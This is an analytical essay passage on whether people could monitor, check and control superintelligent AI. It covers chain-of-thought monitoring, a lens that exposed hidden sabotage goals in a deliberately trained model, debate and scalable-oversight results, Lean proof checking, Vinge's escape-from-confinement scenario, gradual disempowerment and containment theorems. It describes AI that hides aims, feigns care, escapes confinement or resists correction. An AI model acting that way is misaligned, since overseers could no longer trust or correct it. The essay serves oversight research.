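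Astra fits the pessimistic view, but the evidence is one comparison between two models from one company, and it doesn't separate the effect of greater capability from the effects of a new design and new training. The workspace results are more mixed. Larger Claude models were generally better at holding an idea in mind while writing about something else, the ability that makes a chain of thought less informative. However, the researchers could see those ideas with the lens, and their swaps worked better in the two larger models than in the smallest. People could therefore still inspect at least some of the reasoning that these models didn't write down.

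The trend also depends on what companies choose to build. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers measure how well they can monitor each model, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to adopt a new design. If a model becomes harder to monitor during training, the developer could release an earlier version instead. These measures are a burden, and a company that adopted them alone might fall behind one that didn't, which is the main argument for a shared standard.

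AI could help with the reading, since the most obvious obstacle is how much there is to read. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, a much smaller model. Most of the explanations were poor, and only about 1,000, or 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for predicting when the neuron would be active. Single neurons later turned out to be a bad unit to study, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Today's models are also far better at this kind of work. The experiment still shows that a model can produce explanations quickly even when most of them are poor.

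*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* suggests studying whether AI monitors can understand chains of thought that people cannot. Such a monitor might translate the text into plain language, and people could then test the translation. If it indicated that a model was relying on a certain intermediate result, they could change that result and see whether the answer changed as predicted, as it did when "ant" replaced "spider". But if the reasoning had no good translation, the monitor could only report that something was wrong. People would be safer than with no monitor, but they would understand no more of the reasoning, and they would have to trust a machine whose own reasoning they might not be able to read.

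They could earn some of that trust by testing the monitor on cases where they already know the answer. Anthropic tried its lens on a model that colleagues had trained to write sabotaged code. Even on ordinary requests where the code looked unremarkable, the workspace contained "fraud", "secretly" and "deliberately". An AI auditor that repeatedly found planted goals like this one would deserve more confidence than one with no record. But researchers can plant only goals they can think of, so success on these tests would be much weaker evidence that the auditor could detect an aim no person could have described.

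## Whether people can check work they could not have done

People who can't follow how a machine reached an answer may still be able to tell whether the answer is right. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 isn't prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. He reportedly spent his Sundays for three years finding these two factors, but anyone who can do long multiplication can check them within an hour.

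Checking is this much easier than finding only for some kinds of claim. If it were for all of them, people could safely approve a superintelligence's work without understanding its reasoning.

### Checking a product with random numbers

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two matrices, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, by the ordinary method, a computer does 10,000 multiplications for each of the 100 million entries in the answer, or 10¹² in all. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check whether *A* × *B* = *C* with much less computation.

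1. Write down a list *r* of 10,000 random 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, and then multiply *A* by the result. This gives *A* × *B* × *r* without anyone computing *A* × *B*.
3. Multiply *C* by *r* and compare. If *C* is right, the two results always match.

Each check multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes 3 × 10⁸ multiplications. Twenty checks take 6 × 10⁹, less than a hundredth of the original work.

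Suppose one entry in the seventh column of *C* is wrong. The error affects the comparison whenever the seventh number in *r* is 1, which happens half the time. If there are other errors, they might all cancel out for some lists, but changing the seventh number in any such list stops them from cancelling, so at least half of all lists still reveal a mistake. The chance that 20 checks all miss it is at most 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million.

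If only one entry were wrong, checking an entry at random would have a one in 100 million chance of finding it. Freivalds's test can catch an error anywhere in *C* because every comparison mixes all the entries together. It works even against a dishonest machine, as long as the machine has to hand over *C* before it receives the random numbers.

Some claims are hard to check. Confirming that a chess move is the best one available usually takes about as much work as finding it. It is also easier to check that something exists than that it doesn't. Pointing to one security hole is enough to prove a program unsafe, but proving that it has none takes more than a single example.

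### Questioning a stronger mind

Some claims that are too hard to check directly can be checked by asking questions. Suppose a man who can't tell red from green has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says they are different colours. He hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to her again and asks whether he did. If the balls were the same, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 right answers he knows that the balls differ, but he still has no idea what the difference looks like.

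Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. The prover may have unlimited power, while the checker has limited time and a supply of random numbers. A more useful example is counting. Suppose a prover claims to know how many of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways of setting 100 switches satisfy some rule. No computer could go through them all, but in 1990 Carsten Lund and colleagues found a way to check the total in 100 rounds:

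1. The checker rewrites the rule as a polynomial *g*, an expression built from addition and multiplication. It equals 1 when the switches, each set to 0 or 1, satisfy the rule, and 0 when they don't. The claimed total *N* should be the sum of *g* over all settings.
2. The prover sends a polynomial *p*(*x*), which is supposed to be the sum over the other 99 switches when the first is set to *x*. The checker confirms that *p*(0) + *p*(1) = *N*.
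3. If *N* is false, *p* must be false too, or the sum would not come out right. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. So if the checker picks a random number *r* from a huge range, *p*(*r*) is almost certainly false as well.
4. The prover must now defend *p*(*r*), a claim about only 99 switches. They repeat the process until no switches are left. The checker then calculates *g* once, using all the random numbers, and compares.

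A lying prover has to support each lie with another one, and the last lie is simple enough for the checker to test. Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe, a result known as IP = PSPACE.

The interactive proof is the best mathematical reason to think that weak minds can check the work of strong ones. But it applies only to claims that people can state exactly, and the method depends on turning the claim into algebra. Nobody knows how to do that for a claim such as "this drug policy would do more good than harm", which would have to be written as a polynomial.

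### Two machines arguing

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed extending the idea to ordinary questions through debate, in which two AIs defend competing answers in front of a human judge. When one AI makes a complicated claim, the other attacks the part it thinks is weakest, and the first must defend that part in more detail. If each claim splits into ten smaller ones, six rounds are enough to reach any one of a million steps, and the judge has to examine only that step. They showed that if both sides argue perfectly, a judge with limited time could in theory settle any question in PSPACE.

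Real debaters don't argue perfectly, but debate has helped in some experiments. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. However, the debaters' advantage was mainly that they had read the story, and they could prove a point by quoting it. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried tasks where the judge was weaker than the debaters but had the same information, judges did not consistently do better with a debate than alone.

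The theory has a more basic difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but has only a 1% chance of guessing which step is wrong. The judge can't simply side with the honest debater, because a sound argument that someone attacked without good reason would look the same.

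In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution called prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim into steps, and the estimator gives the probability that each step is right. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low. The estimator no longer has to find the wrong step. If it rates each of 100 steps at 99% and treats them as independent, it gives the whole argument about a 37% chance of being right. A prover that can't identify the wrong step can't easily show that any of these estimates is mistaken.

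They proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater needs about as much computing power as its opponent to win. The main assumption is that the conclusion is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't reverse it. The example shows why they need this assumption, since rating each step at 99.9% instead of 99% would raise the chance that the whole argument holds from 37% to 90%. Long arguments in which every step must hold are often unstable.

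In "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows. They used four games and rated each model's general capability on a scale similar to chess ratings. In their scheme, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The table gives their estimates of how often this chain would succeed when the strongest model is rated 400 points above the first overseer.

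| Game | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

The two lowest success rates are close to the 9% score that a chess player with the same deficit could expect. Success rates fell further for stronger systems. These are simple games, and better methods could improve the rates, but success with one form of oversight clearly doesn't guarantee success with another.

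### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematics should be the easiest place to check superhuman work, because mathematicians can state a claim exactly and break its proof into tiny steps, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains how this works in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small piece of code called the kernel checks that the proof follows from basic axioms without gaps. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

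People can accept the proof without trusting the model that wrote it or following its reasoning, but they have to know exactly which theorem the computer has checked. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both numbers have the natural number type, which has no negatives. Someone who forgot this could write a statement that looked right but meant something else.

Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard thinks people should ask about any Lean proof written by an AI:

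- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

A computer can help with the last three. The first needs a person who understands the statement, though not the proof.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must always continue to do so, or whether the equations can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents, working in parallel for 88 hours, found a case where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. GPT-6 Astra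 then spent another 17 hours writing and verifying the proof in Lean.

According to the description in OpenAI's code repository, the formal theorems correspond to two of the four statements the Clay Institute would accept as a solution. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* contains separate formal versions of all four, so people can compare OpenAI's theorems with statements OpenAI did not write.

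Mathematicians could follow much less of the written proof, which is 166 pages long. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". The mathematicians and the reporters treated the proof as probably correct.

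The Lean check doesn't establish that the written proof is correct. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in October that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. When an AI translates an argument into Lean, it can repair or replace a faulty step, and the kernel will check only the new version. A reader could therefore be right to trust the theorem and still find a mistake in the 166 pages.

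The result also depends on an outside force acting on the fluid, which the official problem allows. Many mathematicians most want to know whether the equations can break down without one. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution with no outside force, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls stronger. According to Torres, the mathematician Terence Tao considers the proof readable but incomplete.

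### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

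Experts cannot referee papers at that speed. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, more than 200 main results had no Lean version. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The withdrawn papers came from a group without Lean proofs, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. Only 17 of 722 manuscripts had been changed by then, which is impressive, but one day is far too short to find most of the mistakes in hundreds of research papers.

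A Lean file is also not enough if nobody has asked Buzzard's questions about it. When he published them in November, nobody had yet run the last two tests on many of the October results. OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the group confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group had not endorsed them.

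Lean can't confirm how a model found a proof, either. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can reproduce them with the model. Lean also can't check whether an idea is new. Experts who read an earlier paper of nearly 250 pages on Astra's results told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them.

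One of the October manuscripts claims that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices, the problem in Freivalds's example, grows no faster than about *n*^2.25. The previous record was about *n*^2.37, and the ordinary method takes *n*³ steps. Checking the product takes about *n*². The new method isn't practical, but if the result is right, the gap between finding and checking is smaller than anyone had shown before. Such gaps can shrink as people or machines find better methods.

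### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function is closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed.

People could read Claude's first notable result on the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased version had raised the share of the zeta function's zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two of the company's mathematicians studied the resulting paper and wrote a concise version for experts. Two outside specialists also examined it, and Claude produced a formal proof. Anthropic didn't expect the same techniques to prove the full hypothesis.

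On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had done so. He released about 17 million lines of Lean but no paper. TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* reports that an early written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 68 years to read at ten pages a day.

A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the proof's code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers then accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

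The groups also ran these checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere. They had no evidence of such code, but the proof was 17 million lines long, and nobody could have ruled it out by reading them. People checking a superintelligence's work would need the same precaution.

Sutherland published a separate record of the checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. The record also covers a more general hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function, but not the wider families that Alpöge expects his method to cover. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), some extra checks were still running on 22 November, including a repeat run of the complete proof through Lean's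 standard kernel. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The theorem now looks very unlikely to be false, but people have barely begun to follow the proof. Torres reports that Tao saw on a first look that it drew on large parts of modern number theory. Unwire.hk mentions a draft guide to the proof's methods by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo.

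On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. A specialist had already been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. AI can therefore help people check long arguments as well as produce them. A suspected error is much easier to check than a whole proof, because the AI can point to the page.

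### True, but why?

The first 1,000 odd numbers add up to 1,000,000, and a calculator can confirm it. You can see why by starting with one square tile and placing three more around two of its sides to make a 2 × 2 square. Five more make a 3 × 3 square, and each following odd number adds the next layer. The calculator gives as much certainty about this total as the tiles do, but only the tiles show why the first million odd numbers will also add up to a square.

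Mathematicians mostly wanted understanding from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They had widely assumed for decades that it was true, so certification changed few opinions. Tao told Patel in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution should need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. In Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*, Sutherland said mathematicians would spend years studying the proof.

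The same complaint is much older than these systems. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The mathematician William Thurston later wrote that the controversy arose because people also wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

For practical purposes, knowing that a theorem is true can be enough. Also in 1976, Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, which is guaranteed to be right if the generalised hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. A programmer can now rely on that guarantee without reading any of Alpöge's code. (A slower test has needed no such assumption since 2002.)

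Of the four things a person may fail to understand, people here understand the output, or at least the statement of the theorem, but few or none of the reasons. They are still much better off than if they could not tell whether the machine is right. Not knowing the reasons becomes a problem when they have to adapt the answer to a new situation. If one support of a bridge rusts, engineers who have only a certificate that the original design can carry 40 tonnes would need another certificate, but if they knew why it could carry that load, they could estimate the effect themselves.

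### When nobody can write the specification

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be unusually easy to check because the hypothesis is short and mathematicians already agree on what it means. Most important decisions are harder to check. Suppose a superintelligence proposes a plan to reduce hospital deaths, and a government requires a formal proof that the plan will cut deaths within 30 days of admission by 10%. Hospitals might then meet the target by keeping dying patients alive until the 31st day or by refusing to admit them.

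People could add more conditions, but a machine might still satisfy them all in a way that nobody had considered and that its users would hate, even though its proof was valid and people had checked it correctly.

A formal proof also concerns a model of the world, and nobody can formally prove that the model is accurate. In 2009 a team led by Gerwin Klein proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. The proof was roughly 200,000 lines long and assumed, among other things, that the hardware worked correctly. Any proof about the hospital plan would need much bigger assumptions about how patients, doctors and diseases behave.

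Without a good specification, people have to rely on trials, expert judgement or something like debate. Trials work best when a mistake shows up quickly and people can reverse it. They are much less useful for a plan that can be carried out only once or whose harm would take 20 years to appear.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Computer code falls somewhere between mathematics and hospital policy. Parts of what a program should do are easy to specify, and people have measured how fast they can review it. In 2026 the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, or about 48,700 lines a day. (To port a program here means to rewrite it in another programming language.)

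In 2006, the software company SmartBear published a study of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. Reviewers found noticeably fewer defects when they read more than about 450 lines an hour, and SmartBear advised limiting each session to 60 to 90 minutes. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,340 hours to review the Bun port, or 167 eight-hour days without any loss of concentration. Keeping pace with the port would take about 122 hours of review a day, or 41 reviewers if each could manage three good hours.

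A port has an unusually good specification, though, because the new program should mostly do what the old one did. Developers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results, which requires far less reading. But they can't try every input, and a rare failure may appear only after thousands of people start using the program. Comparison also can't help with a program that has no predecessor.

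Reading a random sample of the code is a poor substitute. A reviewer who reads 1% of the lines has about a 1% chance of seeing a single bad line, and might not recognise it. This is like checking a matrix product by looking at a few random entries. In Freivalds's test, a single wrong entry has a good chance of affecting the result of each random check, but ordinary code has no property that exposes a bad line this way.

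AI reviewers can read all of the work being checked. In 2024 OpenAI reported that a model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than human contractors paid to do the same kind of review. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model made fewer false reports than the model alone and caught about as many real bugs.

A second AI reviewer adds more safety if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of serious errors. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of serious errors will get past both. If they learned from the same data and have the same blind spots, nearly 10% might get past both, and people who saw two approvals would be far too confident. The risk is greater if the model that wrote the code is trying to hide an error, because it may be able to predict what similar models tend to overlook.

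## Whether a mind that is not understood would detach from people

Even if people could neither follow a machine's reasoning nor check its work, that alone would not show that they would lose their ties to it. A patient who knows no pharmacology can still talk to her doctor, pay him, share his aim of curing her, and refuse the treatment. A machine could lose any one of these four ties and keep the others, so detachment could take four forms.

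| Form of detachment | What else has to be true | A case where understanding is missing but the tie holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It stops communicating | It gains nothing by telling people things, and nobody can make it do so | Stross's Aineko, whose aims baffle the family it chats with |
| It stops needing people | Machines can do all the physical work that keeps it running, from mining to repairs | Today's language models, which run on computers that people build and maintain |
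| It pursues other aims | Its training gave it aims that conflict with people's | AlphaZero, whose strangest moves still served the aim of winning |
| It stops answering to human authority | It tends to resist correction, and is able to | A chess engine that beats every grandmaster but stops when somebody closes the program |

None of the conditions in the middle column follows from people's inability to understand the machine. The conditions concern what the machine is inclined to do, what it can do, and how well robots and factories work without people.

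Being unable to understand a machine still matters, because it removes a way of finding out whether those conditions hold. Suppose one machine in ten has aims that conflict with people's. If inspectors could read machines' aims and catch nine in ten of these, only about 1% of the machines that passed would be dangerous. If they couldn't read the aims at all, 10% would be. The risk would be about nine times as high, but any particular machine would still be far from certain to have bad aims.

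The four forms can also occur separately. The posthuman economy in *Accelerando* no longer needs people, but that alone doesn't make it hostile to them. An accountant who embezzles from her employer has different aims from the employer but still needs the salary.

### Tools, cages and competition

Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence of his own argument, that people could no more use such a machine as a "tool" than a rabbit or a chimpanzee could use a person. The comparison shows that more intelligent creatures don't automatically serve less intelligent ones. But developers can design a machine, choose which behaviour to reward in it, and test many versions and discard the disobedient ones, whereas rabbits did none of this with people. Even so, these methods may not be enough to make the machine serve people.

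Vinge also rejected a proposal by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". The imprisoned mind in his example thinks a million times faster than its keepers, so it would have about 900 years to plan its escape while they slept for eight hours.

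This prisoner is only weakly superhuman, so its keepers could understand any plan it showed them. The danger comes from its speed and its ability to keep the plan secret, so the example supports the claim that a mind would detach from people, but not the claim that they couldn't understand it. The example also leaves out the keepers' control over the computer. If they pause the program after every answer, the prisoner doesn't get its 900 years. But they also give up much of the benefit of a fast mind, and a less cautious rival might let the program keep running.

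Vinge's best argument is about competition. He thought that any rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than "the unfettered versions", so people would favour the more dangerous models. He expected the economic and military advantages to be so large that, even if every government feared the technology, a ban would only ensure somebody else got it first.

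The strength of this pressure depends on how much the rules cost. Suppose a company's machine makes 1,000 decisions a day and a manager needs ten minutes to approve each one. The company would need 21 people to do nothing else, and a rival that skipped the approvals would save all their salaries. If managers approved only the ten biggest decisions, the work would take one person less than two hours a day, and a rival would save little by skipping it. This assumes managers can judge a big decision in ten minutes. If they no longer understood the proposals, they would have to spend much longer on each one or approve it without really checking.

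### Losing influence without a break

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose their influence through competition, without a rebellion or any sudden jump in what machines can do. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work and thought. Somebody can buy a cup of coffee because she has money, and she has money mainly because other people need her work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP.

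If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on close human supervision fall behind. People see less reason to learn skills that machines will soon have. Wages shrink, so companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. People might try to use the state to protect their incomes, but companies that gain from automation can spend some of their profits influencing laws and public opinion.

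Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the cruellest regimes in history depended on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. That limit would disappear if machines did the work.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. To illustrate the relative kind, suppose people's spending makes up the whole economy at first and grows by 3% a year, while the economy grows by 10%. After 30 years people are 2.4 times as rich, but their spending is only 14% of the economy. They have lost most of their influence over what it produces, and may hardly have noticed. In absolute disempowerment, which would be worse, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people could no longer afford necessities.

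Very little of this requires AI that people can't understand. Every AI system in the scenario could be understandable and do exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues do expect AI work to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, and they imagine an economy that ends up devoted to calculations no human understands. But by then people would already have lost most of their influence for other reasons.

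*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like this one for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The assumption is questionable because AI depends on chip factories, power grids and investors, which depend on working economies and states. If mass unemployment led to unrest or a collapse in demand, AI progress might stall before people lost all their influence. That would still be a bad outcome, and progress could resume later.

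People can also have power without doing useful work. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, but they have votes, savings and legal rights, and politicians listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and that there has never been a society where almost nobody's work was needed. The example therefore shows that a minority can keep its rights after its work is no longer needed, but it is weak evidence that everyone would.

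### Directing what nobody understands

People already direct many things that no individual understands. In the debate collected by Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan gave the Boeing 747 and Microsoft Excel as examples. He added that a company's chief executive has only a human mind but bases decisions on a superhuman amount of work by other people. People were also able to stop funding the Moon programme without understanding all of it. Sullivan described the organisation that sent astronauts to the Moon as a huge structure that formed when enough people agreed to support it and dissolved when they no longer did.

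In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research says that corporations, democracies and religions are already superintelligences, because they can do things that people can't do alone. One of his examples is Kaizen, a Japanese system of factory management. Nobody could teach every worker everything about making a car, but managers gave workers selected information about the wider process, and the workers used it to improve their own part. Weyl wants AI to extend collectives like this. He thinks separating AI from people makes it less useful, and also dangerous, because it loses the feedback that keeps the whole system stable.

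People do the work in all of these examples, which limits what they show about a superintelligence. If an airline's pilots and mechanics refuse to work, its planes stay on the ground, whatever its managers want. Kulveit and colleagues would say that this dependence keeps such institutions responsive to people. An airline whose pilots, mechanics and managers were all AI systems would have no human staff who could refuse. The 747 shows that people can direct something they don't individually understand when other people understand its parts and are free to object, but both conditions might be missing with a superintelligence.

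Weyl warns that separate systems would be dangerous, which implies that people could build them. He might still be right that they would be less useful, in which case competition would discourage people from building them. But companies pay for AI agents largely because they can finish tasks with little human help.

### Services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the assumption that a superintelligence would be a single mind with its own goals. He proposes comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each do a limited task. One of those tasks is developing new services, so recursive self-improvement could happen across the whole collection without any single system having to rewrite itself, as happens in a laboratory that uses each model to help build the next.

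In Drexler's model, people could control a system without understanding its inner workings. A superhuman translation service might need to know a lot about the world, in a form that nobody could read. Engineers could still decide which texts it received, how much computing power it had, where it could send its output, and whether it could change between jobs. Drexler calls this functional transparency. Because its task ends when the translation is finished, the system also has little reason to protect itself or gather resources, so instrumental convergence is less of a worry.

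Drexler also replies to Vinge's argument from competition. He accepts that people may hand tactical control to machines on battlefields and in markets, where fast reactions are valuable. But he sees much weaker pressure to give up control of strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and people can evaluate a machine's advice before acting on it.

That reply works only if people understand the advice. If they understood neither a plan nor the reasons for it, they would have to rely on the adviser's past record. A government that accepted every recommendation on that basis would still have legal authority but would no longer be making the decisions. People could therefore stay in charge of Drexler's services without understanding their inner workings, but less easily without understanding their outputs and reasons. Drexler also acknowledges that competition might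 favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing to the people they advise.

Companies are also free to build agents instead of services. Drexler thinks self-transforming agents would add little value, but he accepts that people will want systems that plan and act in the world. He also accepts that advanced services could help somebody build a dangerous agent. Companies now sell agents widely, which suggests that many customers don't want to specify and supervise every step.

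### A machine with maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, hopes that a superintelligence could care about people even if they couldn't control it. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh, in an Arab News column, describes the proposal as building "maternal instincts" into AI so that it values people's well-being as a mother values her child's. A baby gets much of what it needs from its mother even though it understands almost nothing about her.

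This would preserve shared aims, and probably communication, but not human authority. A mother takes scissors away from a toddler even if he objects. If the machine cared about people in this way, it might overrule them whenever it thought they were making a serious mistake, and they might not be able to tell whether it was right.

Nobody has shown how to reliably train an instinct to care about people, or how to check that the training worked. A machine that had only learned to seem caring might behave like one that did care until it no longer needed people's approval. The instinct would also have to survive self-improvement. Vinge questioned how much sympathy a mind that kept growing could have even for its earlier self, and people would be more distant from it than its earlier self was.

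Rafizadeh suggests that kindness might come with intelligence. He thinks people project their own drives for power and status onto machines that did not evolve under scarcity, and says the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest. He is right that a machine need not share our drives, but it need not share our kindness either, for the same reason. He also acknowledges that his observation about people depends on an unusual definition of intelligence, and that we don't know how a superintelligence would behave.

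### A theorem about containment

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, claim to prove that people could not be sure of controlling such a mind. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published their paper in 2021. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no general method can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt:

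1. Suppose there were a perfect safety checker, a method that could always tell whether running a program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T*. Write a new program that first runs *T* in isolation and then, if *T* ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if *T* halts.
4. The perfect safety checker could therefore tell whether *T* halts. Since *T* could be any program, this contradicts Turing's result, so the checker can't exist.

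For example, let *T* search through the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that there is no such number. To classify the new program correctly, the checker would have to settle the conjecture. But a guard could refuse to run the program without settling it, simply because the program contains an instruction to harm people.

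Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if a control strategy blocks its harmful actions and allows all the others. The theorem shows that no strategy can sort every program perfectly. It doesn't apply to a guard who blocks anything doubtful, including some harmless actions. It also doesn't establish how many useful actions such a guard would block, which is the practical question.

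The theorem also concerns arbitrary programs, and people can often settle particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before they halt. No general method can identify them all. In 2016, nobody knew whether the best known machine with five working states, which halts after 47,176,870 steps, was a busy beaver, because about 40 others with irregular behaviour remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that it was, and a computer checked the proof.

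Alfonseca and colleagues reject the objection that developers could restrict themselves to programs they can verify. They argue that a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation, and would take the state of the whole world as input. The point about language is weak, because the verified operating system kernel seL4 is written mostly in C, which can also express any computation. The point about the world is much stronger, because nobody has a precise specification of "harms people" that covers everything a powerful machine might do.

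Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary systems but argue that developers can build safe systems from parts whose properties they have already proved. An ordinary neural network of fixed size always finishes its computation, so in principle somebody could test it on every possible input. However, an input of only 300 bits, about 37 letters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

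Melo and colleagues' more practical proposal is a filter. A second program, the judge, checks each output before it leaves the system and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. This guarantees that the combined system produces only outputs the judge approves. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge. This is easy if the output must be a number between 0 and 1, but if the output is a design for a device that nobody understands, people may not know what the judge should look for. Incomprehensible outputs would therefore make containment much harder, for a reason unrelated to the halting problem.

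In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) raises a problem that matters more for self-improvement, which is that a certificate for one version of a system may not apply to the version it becomes after modifying itself. He argues that no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether a safe version will remain safe after the next change. He adds that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would also be a general AI and need its own supervisor.

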